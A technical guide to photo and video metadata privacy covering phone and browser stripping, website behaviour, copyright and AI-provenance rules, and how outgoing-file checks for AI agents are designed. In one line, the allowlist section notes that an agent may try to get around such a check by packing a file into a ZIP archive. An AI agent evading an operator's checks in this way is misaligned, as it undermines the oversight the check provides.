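Other tracks can survive as well. One user in importon's thread re-encoded a GoPro video to save space and kept the remaining tracks. The video's bitrate fell from 44,456 to 9,915 kilobits a second, but the telemetry track stayed at 52. The new file was less than a quarter of the old one's size and contained the same route.

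For most phone videos, remuxing with named tracks is enough. It takes seconds and doesn't reduce quality. Transcoding is slower and loses some quality, but it is worthwhile if the video comes from a camcorder or an unknown device, or if its owner has reason to fear a careful examination. Transcoding alone can't remove coordinates that a dashcam has printed on the picture. These have to be cropped out or covered, which also requires transcoding.

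ffmpeg's companion program, ffprobe, lists the tracks in the finished file when run as `ffprobe out.mp4`. An ordinary clip should have one track for video and one for sound. Any other track needs an explanation before the file is shared.

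## What phones, browsers and upload services remove

Many people never run a metadata remover, yet their photos often reach the web without a location. Phones, browsers and websites remove some metadata on the way, either to protect users or as a side effect of shrinking the picture. Suppose someone photographs a bicycle outside her house and lists it for sale on a website. The photo can lose metadata at five points:

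| Point | What can happen there |
|---|---|
| Picker, the phone's screen for choosing photos | the phone hides the location or lets the user leave it out |
| Browser | it converts a HEIC photo to JPEG and may drop EXIF data |
| App | it shrinks or cleans the photo before uploading it |
| Server | it makes smaller copies, with or without the old metadata, depending on its image library |
| Download | the visitor gets a smaller copy or the original file |

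The original on the phone keeps its coordinates throughout. Whether a buyer can find the house depends on the route the photo took.

### How Android hides a photo's location

Android 10 introduced storage rules called scoped storage. For apps that use them, the system hides the location in photos by default, according to Android Developers' *Access media files from shared storage*. An app that needs the location must declare the `ACCESS_MEDIA_LOCATION` permission, ask the user for it, and then request the unaltered file with `setRequireOriginal()`.

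Android hides the location without making a cleaned copy. *Introduce RedactingFileDescriptor* (Sharkey, 2018) added code that takes a list of byte ranges and replaces them with zeros whenever an app reads the file. If a 24-byte latitude starts at byte 900, the app receives zeros for bytes 900 to 923. No byte moves, so the offsets in the EXIF block and the maker note stay correct. The GPS directory can remain, but with zeros in place of its coordinates.

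In a later change, *Redact location Exif tags when no permission*, Sharkey let apps read the location in files they had created themselves, so a camera app doesn't need the permission to see where its own pictures were taken. The same change added `setRequireOriginal()` so that backup apps would get an error when they couldn't have the exact original. Otherwise they might save thousands of altered photos without noticing.

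Ente's *Capturing photo locations on Android 10+* describes how a routine update to the photo backup app's build settings on 29 May 2022 made Android start hiding photo locations from it, because the app had never declared the permission needed to read them. Ente discovered the fault on 6 June and later uploaded the affected photos again.

The redaction covers only location tags, so the app still receives the capture date, the camera model and any serial number. Videos are less protected, since Android Developers states that an app can read a video's location through a standard class, `MediaMetadataRetriever`, without additional permission. If the seller adds a clip of the bicycle, the app may get her address from it even though Android hid the address in the photo.

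CommonsWare's *EXIF Metadata Redaction* found that Android 10 hid the location when an app opened a photo through the system's media index, but not when the app opened the file directly or through Android's general file chooser. Intruder, which tracks security flaws, lists one in which a missing permission check could reveal the location of media to another app on the phone. The flaw is rated medium severity, with a score of 4 out of 10.

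Phones running the same Android version may differ in how they hide locations, because the code that does this is in a component that Google can update separately from the rest of the system (Android Open Source Project, *MediaProvider module*).

### The websites that lost their locations in 2026

Android 13 added the Photo Picker, which gives an app only the pictures the user selects and removes their location. At first, it removed the location even when the app had the location permission. In a Google Issue Tracker thread started in 2022, a developer had granted every relevant permission and still got an error when requesting an original photo from the picker. The older file chooser returned the same photo with its GPS position.

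Developers could avoid the picker for a while, but Google Play then restricted the permissions that let an app read a user's whole photo library. According to a policy summary in the thread, from early 2025 only apps that need broad access for their core function, such as galleries, could keep those permissions. *Prioritize media privacy with Android Photo Picker and build user trust* (van Maaren and Walker, 2025) presents the picker as a way to give users more control over which files an app can see.

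When a website asks for a photo, the settings of its HTML upload field influence whether the phone opens the same picker. One developer in the Google thread tested this with Chrome on Android 14. A field that accepted only images opened the Photo Picker, and the location didn't arrive intact. When the developer used the picker's menu to switch to a general list of files, the same upload kept all its GPS data.

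The developer also reported that the picker had removed only the letters for north or south and east or west, leaving the numbers. If so, the protection was weak. For a photo taken at the Eiffel Tower, the numbers 48.8584 and 2.2945 without their letters fit four places. Paris is easy to guess because the other three are at sea, two in the South Atlantic and one off Brittany. This was a single test, and the developer thought the result was a bug.

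Terence Eden and his wife run OpenBenches, a map of nearly 40,000 memorial benches that relies on the coordinates in visitors' photos. In April 2026, he reported in *Android now stops you sharing your location in photos* that Android had stopped passing those coordinates to the site. OpenBenches' help page, *Android*, now tells visitors that no Android browser keeps the location, that Bluetooth and Google's QuickShare also remove it, and that they have to copy photos to a computer with a USB cable before uploading them.

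Other users also reported the loss in browsers. In a Hacker News discussion of Eden's post, which the site frontpage copied, one reader uploaded a photo with Firefox 149 on Android 13 and found no coordinates. In the iNaturalist forum thread *Location coordinates (from phone) not loading since last update*, the owner of a Pixel 9a had the same problem in Chrome and Firefox.

Some transfers without a USB cable also preserve a photo's metadata, contrary to the claim that only a cable works. One reader said a photo sent by Bluetooth kept all its EXIF data, but Eden replied that Bluetooth removed some of it on all his phones. Another reader's automatic uploads to Nextcloud, a private cloud service, kept their locations. In *ACCESS_MEDIA_LOCATION permission required to prevent stripping exif data when transferring files*, Lund (2025) reported that photos lost their location when shared from a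 phone to a laptop with KDE Connect, but kept it when he browsed the phone's files from the laptop. KDE Connect's developer couldn't reproduce the loss. Someone who wants the location removed shouldn't rely on a transfer method whose results vary between phones.

Google responded with an option to include location data when sharing photos. In June 2026, Android Authority's *Google is working to add more granular privacy controls* (2026) reported that the picker's code contained text for the option, and Google confirmed the plan in August. According to Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over your shared photo location data* (2026), the picker asks "Include location info?" and remembers the answer for that app. The user can change it later with a button in the corner. On 31 August, Android Authority's *This fan-favorite image editor is the first app* (2026) reported that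 Snapseed, a photo editor, was the first app to use the option.

Apps must support the new option before people are asked whether to include a photo's location, so OpenBenches can benefit only if browsers adopt it. Remembering the answer for each app suits a photo editor better than a browser. If Android treats the browser as one app, someone who includes the location for a map of benches might later send a photo's location to the site where she sells her bicycle, without being asked again. To prevent this, browsers would need to ask separately for each website.

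### iPhones and the difference between the library and the camera

The first removals on iPhones seem to have been partly accidental. Henry (2020), in *Uploading photos from iOS photo library strips EXIF data*, told the developers of WebKit, Safari's browser engine, that iOS 13 removed the EXIF data from photos uploaded through Safari. He ran a photo hosting service where users' photos were losing their dates and file names, and he first suspected that this was a privacy measure.

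By December 2022, Henry had tested every combination of format and upload size, and only HEIC photos uploaded at "Actual Size" lost their EXIF data. Those were the default settings, so most users lost the data. But anyone who had set the camera to save JPEGs could still upload the GPS position. Henry concluded that Apple had removed the data by mistake, since a deliberate privacy measure would have been unlikely to miss JPEGs.

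Later versions treat the location separately from the rest:

| Version | Photo from the library | New photo taken from the upload form |
|---|---|---|
| iOS 16.4 | keeps date, camera settings and file name; loses location | loses location |
| iOS 17 | the user can choose whether to include the location | loses location |

A user who tested an iPhone 14 with iOS 17 in September 2023 found that a photo uploaded from the library still had its GPS data. The seller should therefore check the picker's options instead of assuming that the phone has removed her address.

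Sam W (2023) reported in *Uploading from camera on iOS unconditionally strips EXIF GPS location data* that the camera behaves differently. If a user takes the picture from within the upload form, the website gets no location, and the user cannot choose to include it. A WebKit developer explained that the browser engine loses the EXIF data when it converts the new picture to JPEG. He wanted an options menu for the camera before anyone changed that code. WebKit's bug tracker lists the report as reopened.

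The protection applies only on the phone. A tester in Henry's thread found that Safari on a Mac kept the EXIF data of photos chosen from the same kind of library.

### What the IPTC's tests of websites measured

Once the photo is uploaded, the metadata visitors receive depends on the website. The best-documented comparisons come from the IPTC, which tested photo and social media sites in 2013, 2016 and 2019. Its members wanted sites to keep captions and copyright notices, so sites that did badly in these tests often protect privacy better.

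For IPTC's *Social Media Sites Photo Metadata Test Results 2019* (2019), testers uploaded a reference image with known values in many metadata fields to each site. They checked which values the site displayed, then saved the image with the browser's "Save As" command and with the site's own download function if it had one. Finally, they looked for the original EXIF and IPTC data, including the XMP form, in the saved files.

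| Service in 2019 | Saved from the page | Downloaded with the site's function |
|---|---|---|
| Unsplash, Pexels, Pixabay | no metadata | no metadata |
| Flickr, free account | no XMP | original file |
| Google Photos, shared album | no older-style IPTC data | original file |
| Dropbox, OneDrive | preview without metadata | original file |
| Google Drive | not possible | original file |

The second column can mislead someone who checks only the picture on the page. A Dropbox preview has no metadata, but anyone who can download the file gets the coordinates. Hacklines (2022) describes one user's test in which Google Photos, iCloud Photos and Google Drive all returned files with their descriptions and dates intact.

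In earlier tests, metadata removal varied by site and year. PetaPixel's *Study Looks Into Whether Photo Websites Play Nicely with Copyright Metadata* (2013) reported on 15 sites. The IPTC's managing director told Apogee Photo Magazine that eight of them, including Pinterest and Tumblr, kept metadata however a visitor saved the picture, while five, including Facebook and Twitter, never kept it. In the IPTC (2016) test, ten of 15 sites removed at least some metadata from downloads.

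The 2016 testers also noticed that some sites removed metadata only from pictures they resized. Suppose the marketplace shrinks every picture wider than 2,048 pixels. It would resize the seller's 4,000-pixel photo and remove her address, but leave a 1,600-pixel copy unchanged. An agent that first shrinks photos to save bandwidth, using a program that copies EXIF data, would publish the address that the site would have removed from the larger file.

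The table may not show whether GPS positions were removed, because the tests reported results for whole formats. "No XMP", for example, leaves open whether the coordinates in EXIF survived. The reference image was a photograph, so the results don't cover videos or the text chunks in PNGs, and they are seven years old. Web tables of what each social network removes today often contradict one another and give no method, so a test of the exact upload route, with the date recorded, is better evidence.

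### What a site can keep or add

IPTC's *What does Facebook do with your photo metadata* reports that in 2019 Facebook removed all XMP from photos but kept several rights fields, including the creator's name. A photographer who had entered her real name in that field would still have published it with the photo.

Facebook apparently also wrote two values of its own into the older IPTC fields. The Instructions value began with "FBMD" and stayed the same when another user saved the picture and uploaded it again, while the Job Id changed with each upload. Facebook hadn't documented either value, and the IPTC didn't claim to know their purpose. Two files with the same long Instructions value probably come from the same earlier upload. An agent that reuses a picture from Facebook should remove these fields as well.

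A site may also keep metadata that it removes from the public copy. David Riecks, who worked on the IPTC tests, wrote in *Social Media Networks Stripping Data from Your Digital Photos* that Facebook extracted captions from uploaded pictures and displayed them on the page, even though the downloadable copies no longer contained them. The server must have read the metadata before removing it. Riecks added that some networks keep the original upload while showing visitors a smaller version. A site that does this can still read the location, and it may later publish the original, expose it in a data breach or hand it over under a court order.

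Visitors to Wikimedia Commons, the media library behind Wikipedia, can download the original files. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Video2commons scrubbing metadata*, a user complained that an upload tool had removed the location from a video, because the video's page didn't show one. Another user downloaded the original and found the coordinates +38.8944 and -77.0560, at the Kennedy Center in Washington, and the phone's model, a Pixel 7. The tool had kept the location when it converted the video to another format, but the page didn't display the location or the phone model.

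### Sending a photo or sending a file

Messaging apps often let users send a picture either as a photo or as a file. If a user sends it as a photo, the app typically shrinks and re-encodes it to send it faster, which normally removes the metadata. If she sends it as a file or document, the app is supposed to deliver the original bytes unchanged, including the GPS position, the thumbnail and any trailer.

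People often choose the file option for better quality, for example to send a sharp screenshot, without realising that it affects privacy. However, if Android has already hidden the location from the app, the app can't send it, even as a file.

With end-to-end encryption, the service's server can't read the picture, so only the sender's app can remove the metadata. A program that sends encrypted messages without the official app has to remove it itself. Telegram's ordinary chats and bots don't use end-to-end encryption. A Telegram bot can send a picture with `sendPhoto`, which compresses it, or with `sendDocument`, which passes on the file. An agent that switches to `sendDocument` because a chart looked blurry may also start sending the metadata in the chart's text chunks.

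Apps also differ in how they treat ordinary photos. In the Hacker News discussion, one reader said Discord strips EXIF data, and another recalled that Element, an encrypted messenger, had long left location data in photos, though neither described a test.

### Where agents publish files

Agents mostly publish to places that keep files intact. A software repository or an e-mail system would be of little use if it changed people's files. Only the cloud-storage row below is based on the IPTC's test. The other rows are inferred from how the software normally works, and an operator can change the settings.

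| Destination | Are the original bytes available? |
|---|---|
| Git repository | yes, including earlier versions |
| Static website | yes, unless the build process makes new images |
| WordPress | normally yes, alongside resized copies |
| Issue tracker | often; some clean certain formats |
| Chat attachment | usually for files; photos depend on the service |
| E-mail attachment | yes |
| Cloud-storage link | yes, if the recipient can download the file |

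Git, the system in which most programmers store their code, identifies each file by a hash of its contents. If a hosting service removed the GPS position from a photo, the hash would no longer match, so the service has to keep every byte. If an agent commits a photo, notices the coordinates and commits a cleaned version, Git stores both, and anyone with access to the history can retrieve the original. The agent has to clean the photo before the first commit, because rewriting the history later doesn't remove the original from copies other people have already made.

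A static website's server sends files as they are, including any metadata in photos. The personal page *image metadata* warns that Neocities, a free web host, doesn't remove metadata from photos. AUSCERT, an Australian cyber security organisation, describes people finding coordinates in their colleagues' profile pictures that could have revealed where those colleagues lived. Some site generators create smaller images during the build, but the originals may still be online at their own addresses.

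WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, stores the uploaded photo and makes several smaller copies. Since version 5.3, it also makes a reduced version of very large photos and adds `-scaled` to the name. A visitor who sees `bike-scaled.jpg` can usually guess that the original is at `bike.jpg`. Even the smaller copies may contain the location. WordPress 6 is written to keep EXIF, XMP and IPTC data when it resizes photos with ImageMagick, but the copies lose this data when it uses GD, the other common library.

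Issue trackers differ in whether they remove metadata. Bugzilla, which hosts the WebKit reports, stores attachments unchanged. GitLab runs ExifTool on JPEG and TIFF attachments and keeps only a few tags, including orientation and copyright. It doesn't clean PNG screenshots or photos in a GitLab repository. In 2021, attackers could use this cleaning step to take over GitLab servers by uploading a file that exploited a flaw in ExifTool. Version 12.24 of ExifTool fixed the flaw.

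E-mail programs encode an attachment as text for transport, and the recipient's program decodes it into the same bytes, so its metadata survives. Some phone apps offer to shrink pictures first, but an agent that sends mail through a server normally attaches the file unchanged. Embedding the picture in the message instead of attaching it does not affect its metadata.

To check whether any service changes uploaded files, a tester can upload a harmless sample with invented coordinates, download it again without logging in, and run `sha256sum` on both files. If the hashes match, the service delivers the original file with its metadata intact. If they differ, something changed, but the tester still has to read the downloaded file's metadata to find out what was removed. The test should cover every version a visitor can reach, especially the preview and the full-size download.

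### An agent on a server

The protections on Android and iPhones work when a person passes a photo from the phone's library to an app or website. An agent on a server usually opens a file from a folder and sends it through an API, an interface for programs, so the photo doesn't pass through Photo Picker, which would hide the coordinates, or Safari, which would convert the picture. A command such as `curl -F "file=@bike.jpg"` sends the file's bytes unchanged.

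The files in the folder may well keep more metadata than the copies a website would get from the phone. People fill the folder from USB copies, backups and synchronised cloud storage, and the makers of backup and sync tools try to preserve location data. Ente uploaded photos again to restore it. An agent that operates a desktop browser has much the same problem, because the browser generally uploads the selected file unchanged.

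Official apps may also remove metadata from photos on the device before uploading them. An agent that uses the same service's API skips that step, and the server may not repeat it. A photo that would lose its location data when posted from the app can therefore keep it when an agent posts it, unless the agent's software removes the metadata first.

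## Metadata that copyright and provenance rules protect

A tool that removes all metadata also deletes the photographer's name, the licence terms and any signed record of how the image was made, which are useful only if they stay with the picture. In the United States, removing copyright information is sometimes illegal. The European Union and California now require companies to add data marking images as AI-generated, and a removal tool can delete that data too.

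### Fields for the creator and the licence

Most programs write copyright information in XMP, using fields that the IPTC defined or adopted:

| Field | XMP tag in ExifTool | Contents | Identifies a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | XMP-dc:Creator | photographer's name | yes, unless it's a pseudonym or a company |
| Copyright notice | XMP-dc:Rights | usually a year and the owner | usually |
| Usage terms | XMP-xmpRights:UsageTerms | the licence in words | rarely |
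| Web statement of rights | XMP-xmpRights:WebStatement | link to the licence | only if the link does |
| Creator's contact info | XMP-iptcCore:CreatorContactInfo | address, telephone, e-mail | yes |
| Digital source type | XMP-iptcExt:DigitalSourceType | whether a camera or an AI system made the picture | no |

In the older IPTC block, the creator field is called By-line and the copyright field is called CopyrightNotice. Neither is meant for GPS coordinates or a camera's serial number.

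### What section 1202(b) forbids

Section 1202(b) of US copyright law protects "copyright management information", which includes a work's title, author, owner and terms of use. It forbids intentionally removing this information without authority from the copyright owner or the law, and distributing copies while knowing it was removed without that authority. It doesn't forbid deleting only a photo's GPS position, or copyright owners stripping metadata from their own photos.

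Both prohibitions also require the person to know that the act will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" a copyright infringement. For civil claims, having reasonable grounds to know is enough, according to the statute's text in the Department of Justice's *Integrity of Copyright Management Information*.

The leading case on photo metadata is *Stevens v. CoreLogic, Inc.* (2018), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Robert Stevens and Steven Vandel photographed houses for estate agents, who uploaded the pictures to property databases that ran on CoreLogic's software. The software made smaller copies and deleted the originals. The copies lost their EXIF data because the software's image libraries could not read or write it. After the photographers sued, CoreLogic changed the software to restore EXIF, but the photographers said it still removed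 IPTC fields.

The photographers argued that without the metadata, someone might use their pictures undetected. The Ninth Circuit replied that this is possible whenever anyone removes copyright information, so if that possibility were enough, the knowledge requirement would have no effect. The photographers had to offer evidence that infringement was "likely, albeit not certain" to result. Their own testimony counted against them, because Vandel had never looked at the metadata of a photo in such a database before the lawsuit, and Stevens hadn't realised that one could read metadata from a picture on the web.

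In *Stevens v. CoreLogic, Inc.*, the Ninth Circuit also relied on the history of the 1996 treaty behind the statute. The treaty's first draft banned removal without mentioning infringement, and negotiators added the link to infringement after delegates asked for it. The court later refused to rehear the case but amended its opinion, which now makes clear that reasonable grounds to be aware of the probable effect are enough.

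Victor Elias, a hotel photographer, had a better argument because he did search the web for his name and could find pages through embedded keywords. The company Shiji had converted hotels' pictures, including 220 of his, to JPEG for travel websites, which sometimes erased the metadata. The Eleventh Circuit still ruled against him in *Victor Elias Photography, LLC v. Ice Portal, Inc* (2022), because there was no evidence that Shiji knew photographers used metadata this way, or that the infringers he had found took their copies from the travel sites. The infringers could have deleted the metadata themselves or taken a screenshot. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, as JURIST's *US Supreme Court declines to review dismissal of copyright metadata removal lawsuit* (2023) reports.

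In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, decided on 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered programmers' complaint that the AI coding tools Copilot and Codex reproduced their code without its copyright notices. The court held that the tools, as the complaint described them, create new works that never contained the notices, so there was nothing to remove. But it rejected the idea that a copy must be identical to the original. According to the National Law Review's *DMCA Requirements for CMI Removal Not Always Met in AI Code Writing*, minor cosmetic changes won't necessarily protect someone who reproduces a work and removes its copyright information.

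An agent that crops a photographer's picture and deletes her name is therefore much closer to the forbidden act than one that generates a new picture. Its operator would still normally lack the required knowledge if the agent cleans every file for privacy and uses the picture under a licence. The risk is higher if the agent republishes pictures without permission, since a missing name then helps to conceal the operator's own infringement. It is also higher if a photographer has written to say that she tracks copies through metadata. The Eleventh Circuit gave knowledge of that practice as an example of what Elias's evidence lacked.

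Neither photo case decided whether automatic removal counts as "intentional", so an operator can't assume it doesn't. Statutory damages can reach $25,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules*. If a court treated each of Elias's 220 photographs as one violation, the maximum would be $5.5 million. A licence can also require the user to keep metadata whatever the statute says, as one of Elias's did for a resort that wasn't among Shiji's clients.

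### A signed record of origin and edits

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a standard for recording where a file came from. A camera, an editing program or an image generator writes the record, called a manifest, and signs it. It has three main parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Assertions | separate statements, such as "made by an AI model" or "cropped", and a hash of the file |
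| Claim | a list of the assertions, with a hash of each |
| Signature | a digital signature over the claim, with a certificate naming the signer |

If someone changes an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If they change the claim too, the signature fails. The signature shows who vouched for the statements and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are true. For example, a camera can sign a photograph of a fake image displayed on a screen.

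JPEG files store the manifest in an APP11 segment (marker FF EB), or across several if the manifest is large. PNG files store it in a caBX chunk, and HEIC and MP4 files use a `uuid` box.

Suppose a signed JPEG is 3,000,000 bytes long and its manifest takes up 40,000. The manifest can't contain a hash of itself, so the signing program records which bytes it left out and hashes the other 2,960,000. The hashed bytes normally include the EXIF block as well as the compressed picture. Changing a single GPS digit therefore changes the hash, even though the picture looks the same.

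| Action | Manifest in the new JPEG | Result of a check |
|---|---|---|
| `exiftool -all=` | deleted | no record found |
| re-encoding with mat2 | not copied | no record found |
| `exiftool -gps:all=` | normally copied | hash doesn't match |
| Android's zeros over the location | unchanged | hash doesn't match, unless the signer left those bytes out |

The last two results are the worst for someone who wants privacy, because the manifest and any personal data in it remain, and the mismatch makes a genuine picture look tampered with. To keep a valid record after an edit, a program has to sign a new manifest that includes the old one as an "ingredient". An agent needs its own signing certificate that verifiers trust to do this.

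### Finding the manifest of a stripped file

A company can also store a copy of the manifest in an online database and link it to the picture itself. One way is to watermark the picture before publication by hiding an identifier in its pixel values. If someone later removes the metadata, a checking program reads the identifier from the pixels and uses it to retrieve the manifest from the database. If the watermark is robust, cleaning the picture with mat2 doesn't break this link.

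The other way is to calculate a fingerprint from what the picture looks like. A simple method shrinks the picture to 9 by 8 grey pixels and records whether each pixel is brighter than its right-hand neighbour. Each of the 8 rows gives 8 comparisons, so the fingerprint has 64 bits. Recompression may flip two or three of them, whereas an unrelated picture typically differs in about half. The program looks for the closest fingerprint in the database. This also works for pictures that nobody watermarked, but it may confuse two photographs from the same burst.

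C2PA calls both methods soft bindings. The stripped file's hash won't match the one in the recovered manifest, because the file's bytes have changed. A person therefore has to compare the picture with the manifest's thumbnail, if it has one.

### The marking duty in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. For systems already on the market before that date, Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) gives a deadline of 2 December 2026. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Time Running Out As AI Transparency Guidelines Published*.

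Whether the operator of an agent is bound depends on their role. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which aren't binding, distinguish providers, who develop a system and offer it under their own name, from deployers, who use one professionally. Applied to agents, the roles work out roughly as follows:

| Situation | Role | Duty concerning the file |
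|---|---|---|
| A company offers an image-generating agent under its own name | provider | mark the images |
| A business uses another company's agent to make a deepfake for an advertisement | deployer | tell viewers that it is artificial |
| Someone uses an agent privately | neither | none |
| An agent only forwards an image that a third party generated | neither | none |

A company that develops a generator for its own use is also a provider. If it marks each image and then has its agent strip the mark before publication, it can hardly claim to have met the marking duty. Marking isn't required if the system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the input, so an agent that brightens a photograph should be exempt.

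The European Commission "strongly" encourages people who merely forward images to preserve the marks, but says they aren't responsible under the Act. An agent that removes the mark from a user's AI-generated picture before e-mailing it therefore doesn't breach Article 50 by that alone, though the generator's terms of use may forbid it.

Stripping the metadata may not remove every mark. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* explains that the Commission hasn't found any single technique sufficient, so providers need several layers of marking, such as metadata and a watermark.

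### California's rules for generators and platforms

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and amended it in October 2025, in a bill known as AB 853. As amended, the law applies to different companies from different dates:

| Who is bound | From | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of generators with over 1 million monthly users | 2 August 2026 | embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and sound |
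| Platforms with over 2 million monthly users | 1 January 2027 | show provenance data and not knowingly strip it |
| Makers of cameras and phones | 1 January 2028 | offer a hidden disclosure in new devices |

The hidden disclosure contains the maker's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The maker must also require businesses that license its generator to preserve the system's ability to add the disclosure. An agent's operator who uses such a generator may therefore have a contractual duty to preserve that ability.

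"Platforms" covers large social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging services, as well as search engines. Many of the sites in the IPTC's tests removed all metadata from pictures on the page. Large platforms that do this will have to stop removing provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard such as C2PA. The ban applies only as far as compliance is technically feasible. It is unclear how much this limit excuses, because even a picture that has only been shrunk no longer matches its hash.

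Someone who runs an agent for themselves or for an ordinary business isn't in any of these groups. The platform rule doesn't forbid users from stripping metadata from a file before they upload it.

### When the credit is the private part

People may need to remove the same information that these rules protect. Elias's metadata gave his name, street address and telephone number, which is useful for a business but dangerous for a photographer with a stalker. Someone who photographs police violence may want the picture to circulate without her name, and as the copyright owner she is free to delete her name from the metadata.

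A manifest may contain a second copy of the GPS position, the camera's model, the exact time of signing, and a verified name or social media account. It may also contain a thumbnail of the picture from before someone cropped it, so deleting only the EXIF block can leave both the location and a cropped-out face in the file. If the picture also has a watermark, anyone who can query the manifest database may still find a stored copy of the manifest, even after the photographer removes it from the file. To prevent this, they need a version of the picture from before the watermark was added.

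AB 853 recognises this conflict and separates "system provenance data", which can't reasonably be associated with a particular user, from "personal provenance data". Its ban on stripping covers system provenance data and digital signatures. C2PA also lets programs separate the two, through redaction. An editing program creates a new manifest, includes the old one as an ingredient, deletes the assertion containing the location and records the deletion. The old signature remains valid because it covers the claim, which contains the assertion's hash rather than the assertion itself. Some assertions, including the list of edits, can't be redacted.

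Ordinary metadata removers don't offer redaction. For most files, the practical choice is to delete the manifest and copy back a few plain fields, which an allowlist can name in advance:

`exiftool -all= --icc_profile:all -tagsfromfile @ -orientation -xmp-dc:creator -xmp-dc:rights -xmp-xmprights:usageterms -xmp-xmprights:webstatement -xmp-iptcext:digitalsourcetype photo.jpg`

This command keeps the creator's name, the copyright notice, the licence, the record of whether AI made the picture, the colour profile and the orientation. It removes the contact details, location, serial number and edit history. If the credit exists only in the older IPTC form, the user has to add `-iptc:by-line` and `-iptc:copyrightnotice` to keep it. Someone who needs anonymity can leave out the creator's name and the copyright notice but keep the licence link.

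As with captions, someone needs to read the remaining values before the file is shared. A copyright notice may include a home address, and a licence link may lead to a page with the photographer's name. The digital source type can't replace a signed manifest, since anyone with ExifTool can change it.

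## Strip-by-default and allowlist designs for files an agent sends out

An agent that uploads files from a server bypasses the protections in phones and official apps, so its operator has to check files as they leave the agent's environment. This check has two basic designs. A strip-by-default check runs a metadata remover on every outgoing file and sends the result. An allowlist check permits only listed formats, structures or tags, and either removes anything else or stops the transfer.

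Strip-by-default and allowlist designs both remove an ordinary GPS tag, but they can treat unanticipated data differently. For example, a strip-by-default tool may leave a company's private PNG chunk in the file if it doesn't recognise it, whereas an allowlist excludes the chunk because it isn't listed.

### Three levels of allowlist

| Level | What the list names | Example | What happens to the rest |
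|---|---|---|---|
| File formats | types of file that may leave | JPEG, PNG, MP4 | the transfer stops |
| Structures | segments, chunks, boxes or tracks | in a PNG: IHDR, PLTE, tRNS, sRGB, IDAT, IEND | the check leaves it out of the new file |
| Tags | single named values | Orientation, Copyright | the check leaves it out of the new file |

A company's screenshot program might write the employee's account name into a private chunk called `usEr`. ExifTool's `-all=` may keep that chunk, but an allowlist filter that copies only the six chunks in the table drops it, along with the prompt, the XMP and anything after the end chunk. Rebuilding a picture from its pixels is the strictest allowlist, since it keeps only the pixels.

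Allowlist entries differ in how much information they can let through. The sRGB chunk holds a single byte, and the Orientation tag has eight permitted values. The Copyright tag is free text, so any allowlist that includes it can let through a photographer's home address.

### Stripping rarely blocks work

Stripping metadata takes one command and no decisions about individual files. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security staff, advises organisations in *What to Know About EXIF Data* to build stripping into their normal workflow so that nobody can approve an image that hasn't been stripped.

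The biggest advantage of strip-by-default is that it seldom interrupts work. Suppose an agent sends 200 files a day, and 3% of them are in formats missing from the allowlist. An allowlist design would stop six transfers a day for someone to deal with, and that person may well switch the check off after a few weeks. The agent may also try to get around the check, for example by packing the file into a ZIP archive. A strip-by-default remover would let those six files through uncleaned, but it would keep cleaning the other 194.

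The drawback is that stripping often fails without anyone noticing. A filter that can't process a file can either let it through ("fail open") or block it ("fail closed"). An old copy of *exiftool.ex*, a filter from the social network software Pleroma, fails open. It removes location tags from uploads but passes HEIC photos on unchanged and reports success, because ExifTool couldn't handle them at the time. HEIC is the iPhone's default format, so the filter skipped many of the photos most likely to contain coordinates. In a test plan from Moodle, a learning platform, such a gap is the expected result. The tester has to confirm that a JPEG has lost its GPS data and that a TIFF still has its EXIF tags.

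Product descriptions can hide these gaps. Drupal's *Metadata Sanitizer*, a website add-on, uses ExifTool to clean every upload. Its page claims that nobody can recover the removed metadata from the cleaned file, and lists PDFs and office documents as supported types. But ExifTool's changes to a PDF are reversible, and ExifTool can only read modern Word files, not write them. Unless the add-on does more than run ExifTool, the claim is wrong for both formats.

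Stripping can also remove too much. In a Drupal discussion, a developer testing a sanitizing module found that PDFs needed their titles restored to pass accessibility checks, just as pictures needed their rotation data. Adding exceptions like these creates a small allowlist of tags.

Mbin, another social networking program, lets the site's administrator choose how much metadata to remove, as described in *Image metadata cleaning with exiftool*. The `sanitize` mode removes only locations and serial numbers, while `scrub` removes most metadata. Users' uploads default to `sanitize`, which keeps an artist's name or a ComfyUI prompt.

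### An allowlist stops what its author didn't foresee

An allowlist written in 2022 that permits only Orientation and Copyright would have excluded every tag added to the EXIF standard since then, without anyone updating it.

A strong argument for an allowlist of formats is that one leaked address can do more harm than many short delays. If a remover misses an address, the file may be public before anyone notices, and nobody can recall the copies. If an allowlist stops a harmless file, the sender finds out at once, and the operator can add the format.

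The argument is weaker for structures and tags, because the check drops them without stopping the transfer. A list that permits one image per file turns an animation into a still picture, and the user may find out only from the recipient. Depth maps, HDR data, credits and signed provenance records disappear in the same way unless the operator makes exceptions for them.

An allowlist also needs maintenance, since each new format needs a tested way to rebuild it. The amount of work depends on the agent. One that posts charts and screenshots needs PNG and perhaps JPEG, and its list will rarely block anything. A general assistant that mails whatever is in its user's folders will soon need to send spreadsheets, fonts and audio files. Its operator could run the list in observation mode for a week or two, recording what it would have blocked, and then add the formats people use. Observation mode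 can't replace the check, though, because it still lets those files out.

### GitLab's twelve tags

GitLab combines a strict tag list with no format list at all. GitLab's *Class*, a code listing from April 2024, contains twelve tags that the image sanitizer keeps:

| Tags | Purpose |
|---|---|
| ImageWidth, ImageHeight, ImageSize | dimensions |
| XResolution, YResolution, ResolutionUnit | size in print |
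| BitsPerSample, YCbCrSubSampling, YCbCrPositioning | how the file stores colour |
| Orientation | which way up the picture goes |
| Copyright, CopyrightNotice | owner's rights |

Another 17 names, such as FileSize and MIMEType, cover values that ExifTool normally reports for any file. GitLab doesn't regard them as sensitive or as a reason to clean a picture.

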